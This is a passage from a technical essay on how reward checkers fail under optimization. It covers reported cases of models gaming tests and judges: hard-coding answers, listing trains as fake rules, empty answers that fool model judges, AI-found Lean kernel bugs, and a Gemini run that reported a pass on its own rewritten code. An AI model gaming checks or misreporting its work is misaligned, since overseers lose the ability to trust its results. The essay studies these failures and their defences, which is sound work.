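With the frozen checker, the model came to write fragments about 17 tokens long, which scored well and almost never worked. Correction by executing only about a tenth of the programs prevented most of this. Correction by the model's judgments, which were off by 0.32 on average, helped less. The true reward also fell from its peak in the run that executed every program, so some of the decline in the other runs must have a cause other than the checker, such as unstable training or variation between batches of problems. There was only one run of each kind.

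The unit tests are not a perfect reference either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger suite rejects, although inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong.

### Passing the test without doing the task

To test whether a model's answer to a train puzzle states a rule or only lists particular trains, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and check the answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but an answer that lists train 0 and train 3 by name fails. They count any answer that passes the original check and fails after the renaming as a shortcut.

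On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 took the shortcut once, and GPT-5 mini, at its highest reasoning effort, took it 59 times. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the family, took it 184 times and solved only about 3% of the puzzles properly. With the same checker for all three models, the hacked share works out to under 1% for GPT-5, about 35% for GPT-5 mini and about 96% for GPT-5 nano.

Shortcuts became more common as the puzzles got harder and the models reasoned for longer. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low effort. Some answers were undisguised lists, while others were written as rules but had conditions that named individual cars, so a quick reader might mistake them for real rules.

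Reinforcement learning does not always lead to shortcuts. Two open models from the Olmo 3 family trained this way took none, but Olmo 3.1, which was trained for longer, took 13 in 1,000 puzzles. In the controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward and the score after renaming diverged at about step 250 and were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. When the reward came from the renamed puzzle, the gap stayed near zero.

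Renaming closes this loophole but doesn't make the checker sound. An answer could still describe each eastbound train by its particular combination of cars. Those descriptions would still hold after the renaming, but they would be no more of a general rule than a list of names.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects shortcuts in programming by altering unit tests so that they contradict the written task. An agent that follows the description must fail, so a pass implies that it prioritized passing the tests over doing the task. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered problems in one set based on real software repairs. The nine faulty problems in *EvilGenie* accidentally created the same conflict, and agents hard-coded answers to them far more often than usual.

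Cheating also makes a model's capability hard to measure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR gives the model tasks of known length, scores each run, and fits a curve of success against length. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. More lenient counting gave higher figures, and METR warned that none of the three is robust.

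Test suites often contain exploitable holes that nobody has used yet. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, in which an attacker with several attempts found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Training does not always teach a model to exploit such holes. In an experiment that the survey attributes to Zhang, a model trained for 800 steps on the leaky MBPP tests, which accept some wrong programs. The leaks raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common.

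The danger is greater when the producer can edit the test program, but in another experiment in the survey, only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Researchers then fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained such an edit. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. So a producer can also learn a checker's weaknesses from its training examples.

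### Model judges and empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering a weakness in model judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only a short phrase of the kind that opens a solution, but the judge kept marking it correct.

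They then tested many judges with ten such answers, each a blank, a punctuation mark or a stock opening with nothing after it. None of these can be correct, so every acceptance is an error and no human labelling is needed. Averaged over five sets of mathematics and general questions, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Rates also varied widely between sets, with Claude 4 accepting 0.7% on one set of general questions and 28.2% on competition mathematics.

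Ordinary accuracy did not predict this. On VerifyBench, a set of human-labeled answers, Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 89.1%, but the smaller model accepted only 12.6% of the empty answers. Anyone choosing between the two by benchmark score would have picked the 72B model, which is far easier to fool.

Zhao and colleagues repaired the small model by training it further. They started from a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on 160,000 judged answers. That fine-tuning accounted for much of the improvement, lowering the average rate of false acceptance for empty answers from 12.6% to 1.1%, though the worst case was still 11.5%. Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 first sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled incorrect because they contain no solution. This lowered the average to 0.1% and the worst case to 2.9%, while accuracy on VerifyBench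 barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.5%. None of the ten test answers was among the new examples, so the judge had learned more than a list of phrases to reject.

Some other remedies were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the small model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference, worked very well for mathematics, lowering Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school problems from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and the judge often needs to see such questions to grade the answers.

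The repaired judge was accurate and very rarely accepted these ten answers, but the answers were fixed, and Zhao and colleagues did not report training a model against the judge. A later study led by Li, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, examined what happens in training. With an ordinary judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The researchers searched for short strings that each judge wrongly accepted and trained the judge to reject them. This reduced the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two sets of problems.

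However, a fresh search found new strings that the hardened judges accepted in 8.75% to 31% of cases. A checker can evidently withstand one producer, here a small model in training, and still be easily exploited by another that searches directly for its errors.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but not the other two. Biases that had little to do with the task took longer to exploit. The survey also reports that judges that reason before answering appeared to resist hacking better than those that do not, but the models trained on them produced outputs that also fooled the "gold" judge the researchers used to measure true quality. These models reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

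A judge can also apply its instructions correctly while training against it makes answers worse. In work on medical questions that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges scored answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited points that the answer did not deserve grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. Yet other judges, who did not see the rubric, preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of the prompts. The strong judge continued to apply the rubric well, but the rubric did not capture what makes an answer good.

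### Human raters

The best-known evidence on human raters comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge answers from a model before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The tasks were questions about long passages, with an answer key, and programming problems, with test suites. Raters had three to ten minutes per answer.

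After training, raters approved more of the model's answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. Raters accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. This increase came from a change in the kind of wrong answers they saw, not from a change in the raters.

This result now deserves less weight than it first received. In 2025, researchers who had reviewed the released code reported on the forum LessWrong that serious bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they did not find the original effect. It is therefore still unclear how much ordinary training on human feedback raises false acceptance. A rater with a few minutes for a long answer can certainly miss errors, and in theory human raters are subject to the same pressure as model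 judges. But there are far more measurements for model judges, largely because an experimenter can query a model millions of times, while each human verdict takes minutes.

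## Formal proof: a sound definition and an imperfect program

A proof assistant checks every step of an argument mechanically, unlike a human rater or a model judge. Someone first writes the claim in a formal language that gives each symbol one exact meaning. A producer then finds a proof by any means, such as by hand, through automatic search or with a language model. Finally, the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that has to be trusted, confirms that each inference follows one of the logic's rules.

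A proof of "if P and Q hold, then Q and P hold" starts by assuming "P and Q", derives Q and then P from it, and joins them into "Q and P". One rule allows deriving either half of an "and" statement, and another allows joining two statements already in the proof. If a step derived some third statement R from the assumption, no rule would match and the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel checks only whether each step follows a rule, so the result doesn't depend on how plausible the argument is or who wrote it.

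Most people use tactics, which are programs that generate long stretches of a proof, instead of writing out such steps themselves. A tactic may contain bugs, but the kernel should reject any faulty proof it produces. This separation between tactics and kernel goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s. Paulson (2025) explains in *50 years of proof assistants* that LCF's programming language ensured that theorems could be created only by applying inference rules to axioms or other theorems.

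### One proof of False

The soundness of the rules is a mathematical property. If the logic is consistent, the rules allow no proof of False, a statement that is false by definition, or of anything else they can refute. This is true of every proof the rules allow, so it holds for every producer. But the kernel is a program that applies those rules, and a bug can make it accept a step the rules forbid.

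Such a bug does more damage in a proof assistant than in most checkers. In the logics that these systems use, every statement follows from False in one step, so a producer that gets a faulty proof of False past the kernel can "prove" any statement, including 2 + 2 = 5. Unlike the stored table, which works only for the sorting test, one proof of False works for every task. The kernel's soundness error is then 1 on every false claim. Its accuracy on ordinary proofs can still be close to 100% if the bug needs a construction that people never write when they are trying to prove theorems.

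Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding soundness bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a second kernel for the proof assistant Lean, written in Lean itself, notes that a test suite helps most with errors that are frequent and do little damage. Soundness bugs are rare, and they tend to occur in cases the developer never considered and so never tested.

### Honest and malicious proofs

Lean's developers base their advice on who made the proof. In its chapter on validating proofs, the Lean manual defines a proof attempt as honest if the goal is a valid proof, even if the attempt contains mistakes, and as malicious if it is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Most of them are probably attempts to prove the theorem, but the label concerns how much protection the user needs, and the user can't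 tell from a pass whether a trained model has found a proof or a bug.

The manual then describes four checks of increasing strictness. For everyday work, it is enough to look for the two blue ticks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The ticks protect against an unfinished proof of that theorem and against honest bugs in tactics. The user still has to trust that whoever wrote any imported libraries was honest, checked their own theorems and added no unsound axioms. The ticks also appear if the theorem relies on an earlier one that nobody has proved, because Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a proof.

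A command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those behind the earlier theorems it uses, exposes these missing proofs. Lean treats a missing proof as an axiom, so it appears in the list, as does any assumption an author has added. A clean result contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The list also shows whether a proof depends on running compiled code. If it does, the user has to trust Lean's compiler too and can't apply the stricter checks. Even with this command, the user still has to trust that library authors are honest.

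The third check, lean4checker, reads the finished proofs from Lean's stored files and runs them through the kernel again. It catches bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted. It also catches metaprograms (programs that write Lean definitions and proofs) that add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. But lean4checker assumes that the stored files have a valid format and that the producer's code did not compromise the computer. The second assumption matters because Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while Lean builds a project.

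For serious risks, such as competitions with large prizes, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks the exported proof with the kernel and confirms that the theorem matches the trusted statement. This protects against a proof that attacks the computer or changes what the statement means. The user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator's own code, the sandbox and whoever wrote the statement. Lean's documentation for comparator describes an option to run a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust.

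### What AI-assisted searches found in 2026

Proof assistants have long had kernel bugs. When *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* appeared, the proof assistant Agda had 74 closed and 9 open reports labeled "false", meaning that they described proofs of False. The forum thread *Coq trusted kernel code size* cites a rate of one critical bug a year for Coq, now known as Rocq. In 2026, people began using AI models to find such bugs.

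In March a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official kernel but some in independent Lean kernels.

By July the official kernel also had a known bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only by running in the same process as the kernel. Malicious code running there already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

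Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved it. Kumar's file had no missing proofs, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Kumar had co-authored Candle, a proof checker that is itself formally verified, and he used the false disproof to publicise a company that relies on Candle.

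Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the failure in his *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). The kernel omitted a check on one part of a certain kind of definition. Lean's front end, which translates source code for the kernel, makes this check, so only a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel could exploit the omission. De Moura stresses that the fault lay in the program, not in Lean's logic. Nanoda made the missing check but had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug.

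On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The Lean developers had a fix within an hour. They warned in that day's release notes that the bug could defeat even comparator, and urged anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

The two unrelated bugs came to light oddly close together. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available.

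Lean's release notes of 10 August list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. The release notes of 14 September describe three more routes to a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. Each requires deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check untrusted proofs.

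One of the three was in the Lean runtime's memory management, outside the kernel, and exploiting it required at least 18 GB of free memory. The September release also requires a newer version of GMP, the arithmetic library Lean uses, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases. The software that must be trusted therefore includes more than the kernel's own code.

The March search found no soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel, but Lean's developers then fixed eight soundness bugs in less than two months. The search had shown only what one model could find with a given amount of effort. The kernel would have accepted certain faulty proofs all along, but apparently nobody could find them until stronger models became available. Lean was still a much harder target than the model judges that accepted a lone brace or a stock opening phrase, because finding its bugs took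 capable models and, in the documented cases, people who knew what they were looking for.

### Several kernels

De Moura favours having many independent kernels, arguing that a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Lean's slides of June 2026 list the official kernel in C++, two in Rust, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean. They also list a website where anyone can submit another kernel. According to the front page of the Lean manual, the core logic is simple enough for others to implement independently.

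A second kernel should help a lot against accidental mistakes. If two kernels each accepted one in a million faulty proofs, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a trillion. But this calculation doesn't apply to an optimizing producer, which needs only one faulty proof that passes both. If each kernel has a bug, the producer may be able to exploit both bugs in the same proof, as the Collatz disproof did.

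The release notes and the postmortem give a small record of how other kernels handled bugs in the official one:

| Bug in the official kernel or its runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check behind the Collatz disproof (July) | Does not have it, but an outdated version accepted the disproof through another bug | Has the same bug |
| Stored answers that depended on the order of earlier questions (September) | Caught both known exploits | Not reported |
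| Failure to reject certain malformed terms (September) | Accepted the false proof too | Believed not to have it |
| Memory management (September) | Unaffected, as it does not use Lean's runtime | Not reported |

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users have to keep both kernels up to date. The order-dependent answers and the memory bug support his conclusion, since nanoda would have stopped a false proof that relied on either. The malformed terms are a more serious objection, because two separately written kernels accepted the same false proof, and updating both would not have helped until someone discovered the problem.

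Kernels can also be less independent than they look. Lean4lean had the July bug because its code for handling the relevant definitions was ported from the official code. Even programmers who share no code may overlook the same case if they work from the same description of the logic. Frequent updates are also a risk, because anyone who tampers with a checker's distribution can make it accept whatever they like.

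### How much the kernel should do

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, he argues that systems such as Lean put too much into the kernel, the part that everyone has to trust. He says he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and may find a monstrous one tomorrow.

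Lean's kernel handles inductive types directly. These types define a kind of object by listing the ways to build it. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel has to check that these definitions are legitimate, and they can be very intricate. Isabelle and HOL Light, a related system, instead derive such definitions from simpler principles, using code outside the kernel. A bug in that code should make the derivation fail rather than produce a false theorem. Paulson argues that only systems that keep whole proofs as data objects seem to need so much in the kernel.

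Kernels can differ greatly in size. HOL Light's has roughly 500 lines and most others in its family have a few thousand, according to an exchange with Schmalz on the Isabelle mailing list from about 2012. The figure for Coq is 18,000 lines, according to the forum thread on that system. These figures are old, and people count lines differently, but neither explains a gap this wide.

The bugs found in Lean over the summer partly support Paulson's argument. The missing check behind the Collatz disproof concerned inductive types, as did three more of the twelve kernel changes in the August release notes. A kernel that left such definitions to outside code would not have had these particular bugs. But a smaller kernel does not remove bugs in the runtime or the arithmetic library underneath it. Many Lean and Rocq users also want the complexity, because they want functions that the kernel can compute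 with and exported proofs that other programs, such as Nanoda, can recheck.

Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models combines the two ideas. It takes steps towards translating Lean's inductive types into simpler constructions, so that a checker for a simpler logic can validate them. It also detected both known exploits of the order-dependent answers.

### A bet on whether experts would notice

In September 2026, two practitioners of formal methods bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof would fool experts within a year. The proof must pass comparator and draw the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers on the project's chat forum. The person betting that it will fool them wins if it then takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw, which can be an exploited bug or a subtly misstated theorem. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

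The pessimist, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods, expects this to happen. AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on tasks that a program can check, and theorem proving is the best of these. Reinforcement learning also keeps producing models that cheat. It may already have happened in Lean, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found the reported bugs in a deliberate search or while trying to earn a reward. The pessimist has also worked in computer security, where attackers have exploited even the physical behaviour of memory chips, and doubts that reviewers will catch every bug.

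The optimist, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but disagrees about what happens afterwards. Experts can examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and exploits tend to be brittle. For example, Lean immediately reports an error if the bad definition in the Collatz disproof is written out as ordinary source code and checked again. Code that changes how Lean reads a file also needs a few distinctive commands, which a text search can find. The exported proof is only data, so experts can study it without running the attacker's code. The optimist worries most about an exploit hidden in a huge amount of code, and admits to having thought less about misstated theorems.

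The Collatz disproof doesn't settle the matter, because reviewers could see that it was cheating. A two-page announcement that a famous problem has been solved also invites suspicion anyway. A false proof of something everyone expects to be true would attract much less suspicion.

The optimist's argument gives limited reassurance about training. The bet concerns a proof important enough for experts to study for days, whereas a training run may check a very large number of proofs that no person reads. If the kernel accepts a false proof, the model receives the reward immediately, and an expert who later exposes the exploit can only help with the next run.

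### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A formal proof can also mislead when the kernel is flawless, because the formal statement may not match the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Suppose someone formalises it and forgets the word "positive". Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and a proof assistant will correctly accept a disproof of the formalised statement, even though this does not disprove Fermat's theorem.

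The Lean manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. In *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a lecture on using AI systems to translate mathematics into formal language, Naskręcki (2026) warns that a proof assistant's green checkmark can still certify the wrong theorem.

The mathematician Terence Tao raised both problems in February 2026, when a set of ten research problems was about to draw many AI-generated solutions. He wrote that a Lean proof, properly used, can give extremely high confidence in a result, but that one produced by an AI system without supervision from a Lean expert may be unsatisfactory or even worthless. Such a proof may add axioms beyond Lean's standard three or rely on malicious metaprogramming. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that lets someone prove it on a technicality, a particular risk if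 an AI system wrote the statement too.

Printing the axioms reveals the extra ones, and comparator guards against most malicious metaprogramming. Neither detects a faulty statement. Comparator confirms that the proof matches the trusted file, so if that file omits "positive", the disproof passes. A statement's definitions matter as much as its wording, because a theorem about "prime numbers" depends on how the file defines a prime number.

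Formal proofs about software have the same weakness. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives the example of a proof that translating Python into Lean preserves each program's behavior. If the proof assumes that every program eventually stops, it may be nearly useless, because real programs sometimes don't. Models also replace the task with an easier one. The same article describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a deliberately flawed sorting routine. Gemini rewrote the routine correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported a pass.

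Some systems let a producer change what familiar symbols mean. ACL2, a proof assistant used with the programming language Lisp, has a marker that tells the system to trust the code that follows. Someone can use this marker to get ACL2 to accept that 1 + 1 = 3. The plus sign then no longer means addition, but a reader who sees only the accepted theorem won't know that.

An optimizing producer that writes both the statement and the proof has an incentive to choose a statement that is easy to prove, and improving the kernel won't remove that incentive. One Lean user who commented on the article writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. These statements may still contain the user's own mistakes, but the model did not choose those mistakes to make the proof easier. The kernel checks the proof, so a person needs to read only the statement and its definitions, which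 are usually much shorter.

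## Whether to demand soundness, and what raises it

Lean's developers treat every proof of False as a bug, because a kernel exists to rule such proofs out. Anyone who builds a test suite, a model judge or a rating scheme has to decide whether to hold it to the same standard. The argument for doing so is that selection and training search for outputs the checker accepts, and they tend to find a false acceptance when one is easier to reach than a correct answer. The checker's verdicts do not reveal that this has happened. A developer who uses a checker as a target should therefore grade it by what a producer can get past it, rather than by how often it is right about unoptimized outputs.

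The amount of search varies greatly, though. A developer who only picks the best of a few samples, and has good evidence that false acceptances are rare, can rely on the checker's average accuracy. A long training run can make a rare error common, so the argument for demanding soundness applies mainly to checkers that supply rewards.

Whether a shortcut is easier to reach also depends on how hard the honest route is for the particular producer. On the train puzzles, GPT-5 almost never took the shortcut that GPT-5 nano took most of the time. Developers can't avoid hard tasks by training on easy ones, because a model learns from the reward only on tasks it sometimes fails.

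Moya and colleagues proved that a training record cannot reveal a checker's false acceptances. People can still recognise an output that is just a lone brace, so in practice the danger is wrong outputs that look like good work.

### Errors that exist but are hard to find

Real producers have limited computing power, and a checker's flaw may be harder to find than a solution to the task. Wäldchen proves a result of this kind for image classifiers. In his setting, the prover and verifier collude to pass an auditor's tests while exchanging pieces of pictures that carry little information about what the pictures contain. Finding the best such scheme is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Under a further conjecture, no efficient method can guarantee a scheme within a factor of about $m^{1/8}$ of the best, where m is the number of possible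 pieces.

This is only partly reassuring. With a million possible pieces, $m^{1/8}$ is below 6, so (ignoring constants) the theorem does not rule out an efficient method that always achieves a sixth of the greatest possible deception. Hardness results also concern the worst cases, and typical ones may be easy. Wäldchen warns that his results do not yet imply that such deception cannot happen. They also don't cover an attack on a fixed checker.

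Nobody has proved even a partial soundness theorem for most checkers. The evidence that their errors are hard to find is that current producers have not found them. Errors in Lean's official kernel went unfound until people searched it with stronger models. A producer also needs to find a flaw only once if it works on many tasks, but has to solve each task separately. The stock opening phrases that fooled model judges, for example, worked on many problems. Over a million training problems, earning reward through a flaw could take less work than solving the problems, even if the flaw were a thousand times harder to find than one solution.

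### Producers that could cheat and do not

The coding agents in *EvilGenie* had access to most of the test cases, yet they rarely hard-coded answers when the tests were sound. If a producer aims for correctness anyway, a developer may need to know only the checker's average accuracy.

But such restraint belongs to one producer at one time, and optimizing for reward can weaken it. A small share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data was enough to make some models start hacking. Selection can also cause errors when the producer is honest. If someone draws honest attempts at a hard task until one passes the checker, the result can still be wrong most of the time. Good habits in the producer are useful extra protection, but they don't prevent the errors that come from selection.

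### Patching errors once someone finds them

The Lean developers fixed the bug behind the Collatz disproof within an hour of the report. If a checker has few errors and each is soon found and fixed, it steadily improves even if nobody demanded soundness in advance. That is a reasonable hope for a kernel, which has an exact set of rules to match. A model judge has no such rules. Li's team hardened judges against known tricks, but when the researchers searched again, they found new ones that worked. A patch can work on cases beyond the examples used to make it, as it did for Zhao, Liu and colleagues' repaired judge, but nobody can say in advance how far it will generalize.

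Patching the checker also doesn't undo its effect on the model in training. By the time someone notices the error, training has already rewarded the model for exploiting it and changed the model's behaviour. The developer has to retrain from an earlier version of the model or hope that further training removes the behaviour.

### Soundness within a search budget

A more awkward difficulty is that almost no check of work in ordinary language could meet the standard if we took it literally. For any judge, there is some wrong essay that it would accept. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same essay, its soundness error is then 1. The standard therefore can't help anyone choose between a careless judge of this kind and a far better one.

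The sensible middle position is to demand soundness against a stated class of producers with a stated search budget. Let B describe what a producer may use: its model, its knowledge of the checker, its computing power and the number of verdicts it may see. The quantity to report is

$$s_B=\max_{P\in\mathcal{C}_B}\Pr[\text{the checker accepts an incorrect output from }P],$$

where $\mathcal{C}_B$ is the class of producers within that budget, and the probability is over a stated set of tasks and any random choices. If the class contains only today's producer, $s_B$ is its ordinary rate of false acceptance, ε. If it contains every producer and the checker tosses no coins, $s_B$ is the share of tasks on which some wrong output passes. In between, $s_B$ can separate a judge that falls for a colon from one that falls only to a long, directed search.

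The audit of SWE-bench Verified, which gave an attacker several attempts to get a wrong patch past the tests, produced an estimate of this kind. The estimate is a lower bound, because a better attacker with the same budget might have succeeded more often. Only a proof can give an upper bound. An attack used to plan a training run should therefore use a producer at least as capable as the model in training and allow it at least as many verdicts. The result goes out of date when a stronger model appears.

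This weaker demand answers the objection that soundness cannot rank checkers, but it requires someone to judge which producers to include. Choosing only weak producers will make a checker look sounder than it is.

### Training the checker against a producer that tries to fool it

To look for false acceptances before the trained model finds them, a developer can train another producer that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts an incorrect output. The developer adds those outputs to the checker's training data, labelled as incorrect, and keeps training the producer and checker in turn. Anil and colleagues introduced such prover–verifier games to machine learning in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues used them with language models in 2024. Zhang and colleagues report that the training also made solutions easier for human raters to check under time pressure.

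Hammond and Adam-Day, in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, studied when the equilibria of these games correspond to valid proof systems. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. Soundness assumes that the checker is fixed first and the producer then chooses its best reply, so the checker must do well against that reply, not just against its current opponent. A game with this order of moves is called a Stackelberg game. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe Hammond and Adam-Day's training method as an approximation to such a game. They also cite the pair's proof that neural protocols can, in principle, settle the same class of problems as classical interactive proofs.

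That theorem describes what ideal players could do. In practice, training finds a good reply to the checker but seldom the best one, so its result is only evidence that the checker resists the producers found during that training. Li's hardened judges, for example, held up in training but not against the new search. The method also requires someone to label outputs that fool the checker as incorrect, which is easy for school mathematics but hard for work that nobody can grade.

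Debate, in which two models argue against each other before a judge, is related to these games. Kenton and colleagues reported in a 2026 paper, cited by Moya and colleagues, that debate training reduces reward hacking when an AI system supplies the feedback.

### Tests drawn after the output is fixed

Suppose that the checker in the sorting test receives the program first and then draws k random lists. A program that goes wrong on a share w of all such lists passes with probability

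$$(1-w)^k.$$

A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes a test of 300 random lists 4.9% of the time, regardless of who wrote it or why. As in Freivalds's check, the test protects against an optimizing producer because the producer must commit to its output before the random choices are made.

The chance of passing now depends only on w, so the producer can raise that chance only by being right on more inputs. Helff and colleagues saw a similar effect when they based the reward on renamed train puzzles.

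The guarantee covers every producer, but it only supports a claim about average behavior. A program that correctly sorts all but one in a million lists passes 300 fresh tests 99.97% of the time. If the exception is a deliberate back door, random tests are nearly useless against it. Random tests also require a way to check each new answer. This is simple for sorting, since the checker can confirm that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. For a compiler or business software, it requires a trusted second program or a precise description of the right result.

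Repeated attempts weaken the bound. If a producer submits one program after another, each wrong on 1% of lists, the chance that at least one has passed exceeds one half after 14 attempts. Reusing a single hidden test set is worse, because the producer learns something about the tests from each verdict. The bound also requires that the producer cannot predict the draws or tell a test from ordinary use.

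### Audits of accepted outputs

An audit uses a more reliable method to test whether an output the checker accepted is correct. If 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs all turn out to be correct, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of accepted outputs are hacks. Unlike a fixed benchmark, the sample comes from what the producer is making now. A hack that accounts for 1 in 10,000 accepted outputs will probably escape 1,000 audits, but audits become more likely to catch it as training makes it more common.

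Moya and colleagues use audits to change the training itself. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an output and $p_H$ the probability of a false acceptance. Ordinary training moves the model's parameters in the direction g that raises p fastest. From the audited mistakes, they estimate $\nabla p_H$, the direction that raises false acceptances fastest. The obvious correction, moving the parameters against $\nabla p_H$, can make correct outputs rarer along with hacks, because the two share parameters. This happened at first in one of their experiments with a simple decision problem.

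Their remedy, which they call projected audit correction, removes from the push whatever part would change the acceptance rate. The parameters then move along

$$g-\lambda\,P_\perp\nabla p_H,$$

where λ sets the strength and $P_\perp$ deletes the component along g. Acceptance goes on rising at the same momentary rate. Since every accepted output is either correct or a hack, any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct outputs. False acceptances fall outright if

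$$\lambda\,\|P_\perp\nabla p_H\|^2\;>\;\nabla p_H\cdot g.$$

The right side measures how strongly the checker's reward pushes the model towards hacks, and the left side measures the strength of the correction. If the direction that favours hacks is exactly the direction that favours acceptance, the left side is zero and no value of λ will help. The theorem also requires the audits to cover every false acceptance that the model has any chance of making, which is far more than a real audit could guarantee. Moya and colleagues note that partial coverage can be enough if the resulting correction still pushes the model away from the remaining hacks.

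They tried the method on the digit-replacement task, where only 2.2% of test answers were correct after training without audits. Auditing every accepted answer during training raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. The gain is very large, but the setting was favourable. The model had only half a billion parameters, the audit labels were exact, and one hack (copying the hint) was built into every prompt, so auditing even a quarter of the accepted answers exposed it repeatedly. A task with hundreds of rare hacks would be a much harder test.

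The proof keeps the assumption that the checker accepts all correct work. Without it, total correctness can fall even while the correction reduces hacks.

When an auditor's verdicts steer training, training also optimizes the producer against the auditor. If the auditor is a model judge, the producer can learn to satisfy both it and the original checker. In Reddy and Karmakar's training runs, corrections based on a model's opinion helped less than corrections based on running the programs. An audit gives an average over one producer's current outputs. That average is only as trustworthy as the auditor and doesn't apply to other producers.

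### Spot checks on human judgment

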